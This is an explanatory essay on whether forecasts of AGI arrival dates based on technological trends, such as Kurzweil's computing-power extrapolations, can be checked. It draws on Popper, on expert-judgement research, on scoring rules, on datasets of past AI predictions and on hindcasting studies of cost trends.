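# Can AGI forecasts based on technological trends be checked, and is judging the underlying theory a better test?

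## How a technological trend becomes a date for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. A chess program or a speech recogniser does one kind of work; an AGI could carry what it knows from one kind of work to another and cope with problems that nobody had prepared it for. Writers set the bar at different heights. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list eight definitions, which run from a machine that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people to one that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. (Language models drafted most of their review, which the research organisation RAND published; the researchers directed and checked the work.)

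Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It began as a 1965 forecast by Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*, Moore drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975, when he expected a chip to hold 65,000 components. His forecast had the number doubling every year, and he later revised that to every two years. People now use "Moore's law" loosely for any steady exponential gain in computing. His method, now called "trend extrapolation", is to assume that a measured series will keep growing at its past rate.

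Moore forecast the same quantity he had plotted, so in 1975 anyone could check his forecast by counting components. But there are no past AGIs to plot, so an AGI forecaster has to extend some other trend, usually computing power, and then argue from that trend to AGI.

### Four parts and a formula

A forecast based on a technological trend starts with a measured series and its growth rate, such as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The forecaster then picks a threshold, the level at which AGI is supposed to become possible, which is traditionally an estimate of the human brain's computing power. The forecast also depends on the sufficiency assumption, the claim that reaching the threshold is enough for AGI to follow. The event being forecast is the arrival of a machine that somebody could observe and recognise as AGI.

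The date comes from school algebra. Let the series stand at level C today and grow at a steady yearly rate g, so that after t years it stands at C × e^(gt). Set this equal to the threshold T, take logarithms, and the result is:

years to wait = ln(T / C) / g

For a series that doubles every d years, g equals ln 2 / d, or about 0.693 / d.

Suppose that computing capacity doubles every two years and that AGI needs 1,000 times today's capacity. Then g is 0.347, ln 1,000 is 6.91, and the wait is 19.9 years. It is quicker to count doublings, since ten of them multiply capacity by 1,024 and take 20 years. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who has done most to popularise forecasts of this kind, likes to do this calculation on stage with a doubling every year, which gives a factor of 1,000 in ten years, as Fortune reported.

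In the example, engineers can measure today's capacity and its past growth, but the 1,000 is a guess about what a mind requires, and the forecaster assumes that g will stay constant for the next 20 years. The formula calculates only when a certain amount of computing will become available. To treat that date as the arrival of AGI, the forecaster must also assume that this amount is enough, and this sufficiency assumption does not appear in the formula.

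Because the formula uses the logarithm of the threshold T, even a large error in T moves the date rather little, and people who trust trends rely on this with some justification. If AGI needs 10,000 times today's capacity instead of 1,000, the wait grows by 3.3 doublings, which is less than seven years if capacity doubles every two years. An error in the doubling time changes the wait proportionally. If capacity doubles every three years instead, the original factor of 1,000 takes 30 years rather than 20. But errors in the threshold matter little only if some amount of computing would be enough for AGI. If AGI requires a missing idea, no correction to T, however large, can account for it.

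### Vinge, Kurzweil and the computing curve

People drew curves of this sort long before there were computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) goes back to the historian Henry Adams, who started in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction and came to expect the pace of progress to rise without limit by 2025 at the latest. Two later writers did most to link such curves to machine intelligence. The first, the computer scientist and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, asserted in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was inevitable, but called the technical route to it unpredictable and unimportant. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he noted that computer hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. "Based largely on this trend", he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see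 it before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil then added a fitted curve, an estimate of the brain's computing power and the year in which the curve would reach it. Forecasters still work this way. Sarma and colleagues name Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, whose original median was around 2050, as the most influential of the models that date AGI from computing power.

Vinge himself had doubts about parts of the argument. He thought the software would probably take many false starts, in which case self-aware machines would have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. He also described a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines, where participants could not agree on the threshold. A minority put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do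 far more computing than most people believe, which would make the gap as wide as ten orders of magnitude. At a doubling every two years, a gap of three orders takes 20 years to close and a gap of ten takes 66. The logarithm therefore reduces the effect of disagreements about the threshold, but this one still moves the date by 46 years. Vinge thought that if the gap was that wide, hardware progress might level off before anyone closed it, because designing ever more complex machines would itself need automation that never came. On that view, the trend and the threshold are not independent, although a formula that takes them as separate inputs treats them as if they were.

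The fullest early example is Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He used the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He chose this measure over transistor counts because he expected Moore's law in the narrow sense to end by 2019 and another technology, such as three-dimensional circuits, to continue the growth. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote, so he fitted a curve whose growth rate increases over time.

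He calculated his threshold by assuming that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. This gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy around 2023.

We can check Kurzweil's date with the formula above. His fitted curve gives about 4.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2001. His figure for the brain is roughly 4.4 million times higher, or 22 doublings, so at about one doubling a year the curve reaches it in 2023. If he had used a doubling every two years, the date would have been about 2045. The date depends much less on the figure for the brain. Kurzweil noted that errors of whole orders of magnitude would shift the prediction by "a relatively small number of years". In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to a later book, he halved the figure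 to 10^16 and still arrived at around 2023, since halving it moves the date by less than a year on his curve.

The speeds and prices of the old machines in Kurzweil's forecast were certainly measured, but his series also contains an assumption. From the year 2000 on, he counted the simpler calculations that a neural network needs instead of ordinary ones, because he expected them to become dominant and to cost at least 100 times less. He estimated that this switch made a difference of about six years. Anatomists can count the brain's neurons, but Kurzweil assumed that the relevant computing happens mainly in the connections between them and that each connection performs 200 operations per second.

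Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and wrote that the software of intelligence matters even more, so he forecast a separate date for each. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020 and the software to be largely ready by 2029. His plan for getting the software was chiefly to scan the brain in fine detail and copy its design. He expected scanners to be good enough in time because, he argued, scanning also improves exponentially. His 2029 date therefore depends on a second trend and on the belief that a sufficiently detailed copy of the brain would think.

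Kurzweil's later date became the famous one. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he repeatedly claims an AI will do everything a human can do by 2029, and that people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines by 2045. In that account, he presents the exponential trend as proof that this outcome is inevitable, but the trend is only a necessary condition and so can't prove that.

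### Trends with and without causes

Forecasters can extend a trend with or without a theory of what drives it. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) draw this distinction between AI forecasting methods in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. A causal model derives the outcome from facts about the situation, as a physicist derives a planet's position from its mass and momentum, while a non-causal model only continues a pattern. Armstrong and colleagues count Moore's law as a highly successful non-causal model. Forecasters can extend it without explaining why chip makers keep to it.

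Anyone examining a forecast before its date can inspect a causal model's assumptions one at a time. A non-causal model makes almost no explicit assumptions except that the pattern will continue, which is why Armstrong and colleagues find such models much harder to test.

Kurzweil gives a causal explanation for the trend. In the simplest version of his model, computing power V is proportional to the accumulated knowledge W of how to build computers, so V = C₁ × W. Better computers help engineers learn faster, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, or dW/dt = C₂ × V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁ × C₂ × W. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth, and the g in the date formula is C₁ × C₂. When he adds that spending on computers also rises exponentially, growth becomes faster still. Critics can challenge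 these assumptions. For example, if each improvement in chips took more knowledge than the last, the first equation would fail and growth would be slower than exponential. But the equations don't cover how much computing a mind needs, or whether computing is enough, so a reader could accept them all and still have no reason to expect AGI in 2029.

To get further, Kurzweil relies on the outside view, which forecasts a case from a class of similar cases instead of from its own workings. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of arguing that AI will follow a curve like Moore's because it belongs with transistor counts, hard drives, network capacity and pixels per dollar, which have all followed such curves. They note evidence that the outside view improves accuracy in at least some fields. Its weak point is that forecasters seldom offer more than a general resemblance as grounds for including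 a case in the class. Hard drive capacity can be plotted in bytes, but it is not obvious what one would plot for intelligence. Kurzweil uses an even wider class, grouping biological evolution, technology and computing together as instances of one accelerating process. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the main support for the resulting law is Kurzweil's own expertise.

Some recent forecasters use a trend more closely related to AGI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. This is a real improvement on Kurzweil's series because it tracks what AI models can do rather than how much computing power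 money buys. But a forecaster must still decide how long a task a model has to complete to count as AGI, and assume that a model which reaches that length on the measured tasks would also manage unmeasured ones. Sarma and colleagues consider the relation between such measures and general intelligence unclear. They also write that in older forecasting models, which start from the computing power of the brain, the step from there to AGI is "assumed rather than demonstrated".

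The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Fisher and Severini class among the more cautious believers in a coming transformation, made the outcome depend on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. He thought both likely but neither certain. Evidence about one may not bear on the other. For example, fifty more years of Moore's law would not establish that computing is enough to produce superintelligence. This leaves two questions about any forecast of this type. The first is which of its four parts someone can check, and how long before the predicted date. The second is whether a reader would learn more by judging the theory that connects the trend to AGI than by waiting for that date.

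## Why an AGI date cannot be verified when it is made

Nobody can verify an AGI date when it is made, but the same is true of every forecast, so this isn't a special weakness of AGI dates. People rely on tomorrow's weather forecast because meteorologists have used the same method for thousands of earlier forecasts and could soon check each one against the actual weather.

*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate. The forecasters largely agreed with one another, did better than a forecasting model then in use, and about matched a linear regression, which makes predictions from a weighted sum of measurements. Their accuracy depended far more on what they were forecasting than on differences between individual forecasters.

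An AGI forecaster may be as careful as a meteorologist but lacks the meteorologist's advantages. The first AGI can arrive only once, so the forecaster has no earlier arrivals to practise on. The result comes decades later, if at all. The forecaster also has no AGI to examine, whereas a meteorologist can measure today's air pressure.

### Tasks that suit experts and tasks that don't

Psychologists who studied decisions kept finding that experts judged badly, while cognitive scientists found them competent and quite unlike novices. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both groups were right about the fields they had studied. The decision researchers had looked mostly at behavioural fields such as clinical psychology, and the cognitive scientists mostly at static ones such as physics. In his theory, competence depends on an expert's knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive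 skills and decision strategies, but also on whether the task suits expert judgement.

Shanteau lists ten features of tasks that experts tend to do well. The tasks are repetitive and fairly predictable, and experts get feedback on them. Experts judge things rather than behaviour, what they judge doesn't change, and they agree about what they are looking at. They can break the problem into parts, analyse it objectively and use decision aids, and people expect them to make some errors.

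Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, compared AGI dates with this list and found that the only feature clearly favouring the forecasters is that everybody expects errors. They considered the lack of feedback especially damaging. Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience turns people into experts only if it gives them immediate and accurate feedback, which requires the task to be predictable. Someone who forecast in 1990 that AGI would arrive in 2020 had to wait thirty years for a single result, and few careers are long enough to test a second forecast of that length.

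Armstrong and colleagues recommend that experts break the forecasting problem up as far as possible, or design a simple model and let it produce the forecast, which often works better than asking the expert directly. A forecast based on a technological trend partly does this. Experts can learn to forecast next year's price of computing because they get a new result every year. But no yearly result provides evidence about the sufficiency assumption, and, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, readers still have to trust the expert's opinion on it.

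*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the curve. They correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess ratings are calculated from game results on one scale for programs and people, so the threshold was a measured number in the same units as the trend. According to the same paper, no metric existed in 2020 for progress towards human-level machine intelligence in general. Newer measures, such as METR's time horizon, track a wider range of abilities, but nobody can look up the AGI threshold on them as Russell and Norvig could with Kasparov's rating.

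### What would refute each kind of claim

A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Armstrong and colleagues count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, whether or not it has a date. AGI claims that sound similar differ considerably in what would refute them.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
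|---|---|---|
| AGI will exist some day | One AGI, at any time | No amount of waiting |
| AGI will exist by the end of 2030 | An AGI by then | The end of 2030 without one |
| AGI will not exist before 2030 | The start of 2030 without one | An AGI before then |
| AGI has a 30% chance of existing by the end of 2030 | No single outcome | No single outcome |
| If computing reaches X, AGI follows | Partly, an AGI soon after X | Computing at X and no AGI within a stated time |
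| AGI is impossible | No amount of waiting | One AGI |

Waiting can't refute the claim that AGI will exist some day, so anyone who wants to reject it needs a theory. Physicists, for example, reject perpetual-motion machines because they would violate the conservation of energy, a law with excellent evidence of its own, not because inventors have so often failed to build one.

Adding a date to the claim that AGI will arrive makes it refutable, but only when the date comes. If the forecast fails, AGI could still arrive later, and the forecaster can name a new year. Popper objected to Marxists protecting their theory from failed predictions in a similar way. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) explains that the socialist revolution came in feudal Russia, where the theory did not allow it, and that some Marxists saved the theory by crediting Lenin's genius.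 An AGI forecaster who moves a date isn't necessarily doing the same, because honest forecasters also revise. But readers can fairly ask the forecaster to say beforehand which result would count against the reasoning as well as the date.

A forecaster can also make a prediction that could be proved wrong before its date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has kept score since. In the *Predictions Scorecard*, he marks some events "by" a date, others "no earlier than" a date, and some "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before the end of 2049. A "no earlier than" prediction fails if the event happens before its date. Sometimes he gives both limits, so the event has to happen between two dates.

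Nobody can test the sufficiency assumption, "if computing reaches X, AGI follows", until computing reaches X, which may never happen. If it does and no AGI appears, a defender can reply that programmers need more time, so nobody can refute the claim until someone specifies how much. If AGI arrived with less computing than X, that would show that X wasn't necessary, but not whether X is enough. Even if AGI arrived soon after computing reached X, that would only weakly confirm the assumption, because a new algorithm might have been what made AGI possible.

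Building one AGI would refute the claim that AGI is impossible, but only if the claim is about what machines can do. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Armstrong and Sotala note that, on one reading, the argument is about understanding rather than behaviour, so a machine that behaved exactly like a human being would not affect it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because no machine could recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that amounts to "there is no proof of this statement". It isn't clear what machine behaviour would contradict him. Armstrong and colleagues suggest extracting a weaker, testable claim from his argument, namely that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI.

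Making a claim testable in this way often shows how little it rules out. Bruce Edmonds used a mathematical theorem to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues observe that this claim, which seems to rule out AGI, still allows a program that beats every human in every situation a human would ever meet.

### Scoring a probability

Many forecasters give a probability rather than a yes or no. If someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, neither outcome contradicts the forecast, since an event with a 30% chance sometimes happens and more often doesn't. People can, however, test a large set of such forecasts for calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

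Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes account of this. For one forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. Our forecaster scores 0.49 on each rainy day and 0.09 on each dry one, which averages 0.21 over the 100 days. Suppose a colleague says 50% on half of the days, and it rains on 25 of those 50, and says 10% on the rest, when it rains on five. The colleague is equally well calibrated but averages 0.17, because those forecasts do something to separate wet days from dry ones.

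Suppose the true chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 5%. There is a 70% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by then, in which case the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.0025. The forecaster who was further from the true chance gets the better, lower score. Over many comparable events the first forecaster would do better, averaging about 0.21 against 0.27, but there is only one first AGI to score.

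Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance and another gives it 30%. The ratio of the probabilities they gave to an outcome measures how strongly that outcome favours one forecast over the other. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, the ratio is 0.95 to 0.70, which favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.36. An arrival would favour the higher forecast by a factor of six. Deadlines usually pass without AGI, and this is weak evidence against anyone who gave a modest probability. It is strong evidence only against people who were nearly certain that AGI would arrive.

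We can score long-range forecasts in bulk, though slowly. In the 1960s, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations and wrote that, for each, one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000. They added that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, about 45% of the innovations came about. If we read their 90 to 95% as a probability, Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. Open Philanthropy adds that many items were hard to judge because of their wording, and that it is unclear how far the two men meant to forecast at all.

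An AGI forecaster could build a record of this kind on other questions, which would be evidence about their general judgement. But someone who is well calibrated on elections or chip prices might still be badly wrong about what a mind requires. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted experts, who put validating partly unresolved forecasts among the field's highest priorities.

### Popper on predicting future knowledge

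Popper went further and denied that anyone could predict the course of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against the view that human development can be foreseen from the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends of the past. His preface, quoted by McDonough, sums up the argument in five steps. Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that we therefore cannot predict the future course of history, that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism fails in its basic aim.

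The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper argued for it by saying that, if knowledge grows, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof, and claimed to have given a formal proof elsewhere. McDonough illustrates the point with Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from population growth and the agricultural knowledge of his day. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

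Building an AGI would surely add to knowledge, so Popper's argument applies to AGI dates, but its second step proves less than he needed. Nobody can write down tomorrow's discovery today, because anyone who did would have made the discovery today. That doesn't rule out forecasting that a discovery will come, roughly when, or what machines will be able to do afterwards. In 1995, Russell and Norvig correctly forecast the year a program would beat Kasparov, before anyone had the knowledge needed to build it.

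They could do so because three decades of earlier discoveries had raised chess ratings at a fairly regular rate. Popper's argument is much stronger where no such record exists. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had, no one can plot that idea's past progress, and an honest forecaster can offer little more than a wide spread of probabilities. If known methods with more computing power are enough, the argument doesn't prevent anyone from forecasting a date. So it rules out only some dates, and a reader can't tell which ones from the argument alone. Someone would almost have to know how to build AGI to be sure that it needs no further idea.

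McDonough reports that Popper exempted certain economic theories from his argument against social prediction, because they predict that particular developments will take place under particular conditions. "If spending on chips keeps growing at this rate, computing will reach X by 2035" is a forecast of that type. An economist can check a conditional prediction about tax cuts against what happened after earlier ones. The sufficiency assumption is also conditional, but it has no past cases to check because computing has never reached X. Popper's argument also doesn't apply to someone who gives only a probability, because a person can say 30% without claiming to know what anyone will discover.

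Popper's other objection was that historicists mistake trends for laws. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, while a trend describes one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the circumstances that produced it. Scientists have to test a law on new instances, which a unique process doesn't provide. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Popper says that even the most careful study of one caterpillar would not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. The objection applies most strongly to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, because it describes a single process and he has no second instance to test it on.

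Moore's law is also a trend, despite its name. Armstrong and Sotala considered which changes to history would have broken it and concluded that it depended mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. People can also influence a trend by believing in it. McDonough points out that Marx's books warned capitalists about the revolution and so helped them prevent it. Belief in Moore's law probably helped sustain it, since the semiconductor industry's association adopted the curve in its official roadmap, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention, and gave engineers a schedule to meet. Extending the curve for a while can still be reasonable, but the forecaster should name the conditions it depends on and give some reason to expect them to last.

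### Ninety-five dated predictions

People have kept naming dates, and there are now enough to study. The survey report *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count by the research project AI Impacts of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018. For the best-known collection, which is smaller, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) searched the literature from 1950 to 2012 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor gave a range.

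Excluding the few dates beyond 2100, the predictions had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of 26 years. This spread shows, before AGI arrives, that the predictions can't be accurate as a group. The average squared distance from a set of dates to a chosen year is smallest when that year is the mean of the set, where it equals the square of the standard deviation. So whenever AGI arrives, the root-mean-square error of these predictions will be at least 26 years. Some predictors may still be nearly right, and part of the spread comes from definitions, because Armstrong also accepted dates for partial AI and for superintelligence where a predictor gave nothing else.

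Over a third of the predictions put AI between 15 and 25 years after the time of writing. Armstrong and Sotala discuss the common explanation that such a date makes the predictor's work seem relevant but is unlikely to be refuted during the predictor's current career. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, since people could also choose dates in that range for honest reasons. Armstrong and Sotala found a similar pattern among 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and took this as a hint that newer predictions suffer from the same errors. That comparison alone would be a weaker hint than it looks, because predictions that had failed by 2012 were bound to be fairly short-range. A prediction made in 1970 for 2050, for example, could not have failed by then.

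If forecasters had been converging on a fixed date, later predictions should have left less time until AGI than earlier ones. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, with duplicates and doubtful entries removed, has 65 predictions, and those from before and after 2000 leave similar amounts of time. But most were made within twenty years of one another, so a large change was unlikely.

Many people also suspect that forecasters predict AGI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes-Garreau law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In a 1993 talk, Maes had compared when her colleagues expected to copy their minds into computers with when they would turn seventy, and found that the dates matched. She did not keep the data. Kelly collected predictions himself and found weaker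 support. In about half the cases, the predictor would see the event if they lived to 100.

The MIRI collection counts against the law for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predictions fell within five years of the expected death. If the law held, older people should also expect AI much sooner than younger people, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time, practically zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* explains that the law may still apply to mind uploading, which might save a person from death directly.

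Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It had a column for predictions based on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument, with 62 entries, the same as the number of experts in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread that column. Kurzweil, Brooks and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison because they had given reasons on one occasion and relied on authority on another. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the finding, so the correction applies there too.

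Grace did not have time to redo the analysis, but she published a rough recount by occupation that Armstrong supplied. The table shows this recount beside AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead (Grace) | AI over 75 years ahead (Grace) | Median date, predictions since 2000 (AI Impacts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
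| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

So the groups do differ, but the medians for futurists and for others come from only six people each. We also can't tell from the differences who is right. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, and people with a striking date have more reason to publish it. AI Impacts found that surveys, which also reach people who would not have volunteered a prediction, give dates roughly a decade later than public statements from similar groups. AI Impacts (2015) concluded that AI experts, especially AGI researchers, probably expect human-level AI too early. It estimated such biases at decades, but nobody can check that estimate before AGI arrives either.

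## Testing the trend: how far ahead can a curve be extended?

Forecasters can use old data to test how well extending a curve predicts the future. The usual method is hindcasting, in which a forecaster picks a past year, makes a forecast using only the data up to that year, and compares it with what happened afterwards. Someone who predicts AGI's arrival date from the price of computing can therefore find out now how far off such extensions usually are.

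Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran this test on 53 technologies, including transistors, hard disks, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They used unit cost, which they could compare across technologies. The cost of transistors fell by about 40% a year and that of aluminium by about 2%. Many of the technologies had only 15 or 20 yearly figures, too few to test anything on their own, so the researchers looked for a formula that would predict the size of the errors for all of them and let the results be pooled.

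### A trend with accumulating shocks

People usually draw Moore's law as a straight line on a logarithmic graph, with each year's figure scattered a little above or below it. On that picture a bad year does no lasting harm, because the next figure returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond treat the trend as a random walk with drift instead. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

this year's y = last year's y + μ + n

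where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Nothing pulls the cost back to an old line, so the shocks add up. This version also made better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes. These changes add up to the total change over the period, so the average is the last value minus the first, divided by m, and the values in between don't affect it. The forecaster then extends the trend t years from the latest value at the estimated rate.

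Such a forecast can miss because of what happens later. The next t years bring t new shocks, each with variance K², and if they are independent their variances add up to K²t. It can also miss because the forecaster got the drift slightly wrong. An average of m shocks has variance K²/m. The forecaster applies the wrong rate for t years, which multiplies the error by t and its variance by t², giving K²t²/m. Together:

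variance of the error = K²(t + t²/m)

A misjudged growth rate adds more to the forecast error than new shocks do once t, the number of years forecast, exceeds m, the number of years of data. With ten years of data, the growth rate is therefore the larger source of error in a forecast more than ten years ahead.

If the yearly noise K is 0.2, the cost typically lands about 20% above or below where the drift alone would put it. With ten years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is 0.04 × (10 + 10) = 0.8. The typical error is the square root of this, 0.89 in the logarithm, or a factor of 2.4 either way. In a series that doubles every two years, the logarithm changes by 0.347 a year, so this error equals about 2.6 years of progress.

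Farmer and Lafond then compared the formula with real errors. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with t as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. To match them, Farmer and Lafond had to assume correlated shocks, in which each year's shock includes 0.63 of the previous year's. A slow year then tends to be followed by another slow year, so the shocks cancel out less.

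*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple correction for this. If θ is the share carried over, the variance grows by a factor of roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63. The table continues the example, with ten years of data, K = 0.2 and a two-year doubling, but uses Farmer and Lafond's fuller formula for the correlated shocks.

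| Years ahead | Typical error, independent shocks | In years of progress | Typical error, correlated shocks | In years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 1.7 | 1.6 | factor of 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | factor of 2.4 | 2.6 | factor of 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | factor of 4.7 | 4.5 | factor of 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 | factor of 8.9 | 6.3 | factor of 19 | 8.5 |

These are single standard deviations, so about one forecast in three would miss by more. They also leave out the uncertainty about K, which the forecaster has to estimate from the same few years.

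The value 0.63 deserves some suspicion, since Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the errors they wanted to explain. When they estimated the correlation directly from the individual series, they got a weighted average of only 0.25. However, a single number matched the errors at 20 horizons, and they point out that this could easily have failed.

The example also slightly understates the error for fast technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology improved, the noisier its progress was, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate. For a technology that doubles every two years, this implies a K of 0.28 instead of 0.2, which raises the typical error ten years ahead, with correlated shocks, from 3.4 to 4.9 years of progress. Because noise grows almost in proportion to speed, a trend that doubles every year gives hardly more precise dates than one that doubles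 every two years.

Even so, these are respectable results for a method that uses no knowledge of how the technologies work. For comparison, Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Their method also produces forecasts that can be scored. Using 33 years of solar module prices, they expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year and gave a probability of about 5% that the 2030 price would be at or above its 2013 level.

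### Which technologies get tested

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. They looked at each cost series from beginning to end before deciding whether to keep it, which no real forecaster can do.

The hindcasts measure how well trends extend for technologies that do turn out to improve, but a forecaster who has just started plotting a technology's progress doesn't know whether it will. For example, the first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells found their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. By 2013, the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times as expensive. A forecaster in 1960 couldn't have known which of the two belonged in a study of improving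 technologies.

Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis with random halves of their technologies and got much the same errors. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few series, but if the whole sample is favourable, random halves of it will be too. Lafond and colleagues, who used 51 of the same technologies, say that most of the data came from curves in the literature rather than from a representative sample. Researchers have little reason to publish a cost curve for a product that never got cheaper, and no reason to publish one for a product that companies abandoned after three years.

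Despite this selection, progress tended to be somewhat slower than the longer forecasts predicted. The evidence for this optimistic bias appears only beyond 11 years, where there are fewer forecasts and fewer technologies. AGI forecasters usually look further ahead than that, so even weak evidence of it is relevant.

Selection is less of a worry for computing, which has been getting cheaper for a century, but changes in quality are a worry for nearly every technology. Farmer and Lafond call finding units that keep their meaning over time a ubiquitous problem. Unlike a kilowatt-hour of electricity, a television set is not the same product today as it was in 1960. They expect better units would have improved their forecasts, which is plausible for televisions.

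### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law makes cost depend on the date. In 1936, Wright published a study of aeroplanes that led to a different rule, in which cost depends on experience. Under Wright's law, each doubling of the total number of units ever produced lowers the cost by the same fraction. In logarithms it is a straight line:

log cost = constant + ω × log cumulative production

If cumulative production grows at a steady yearly rate r, its logarithm rises by r each year and, under Wright's law, the logarithm of the cost changes by ωr. This is the same as Moore's law with a drift of μ = ωr, so nobody can tell the two laws apart in such a period. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate ω at −0.380, which means that each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by about 23%, and r at 0.318. The product is −0.121, which matches the drift they measured directly.

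Lafond and colleagues tested how well Wright's law and Moore's law would have predicted past data. For Wright's law they used the production that actually followed, which a real forecaster would not know, but its forecasts were still only slightly better than those from Moore's law. Production had mostly grown so smoothly that elapsed time was almost as good a predictor.

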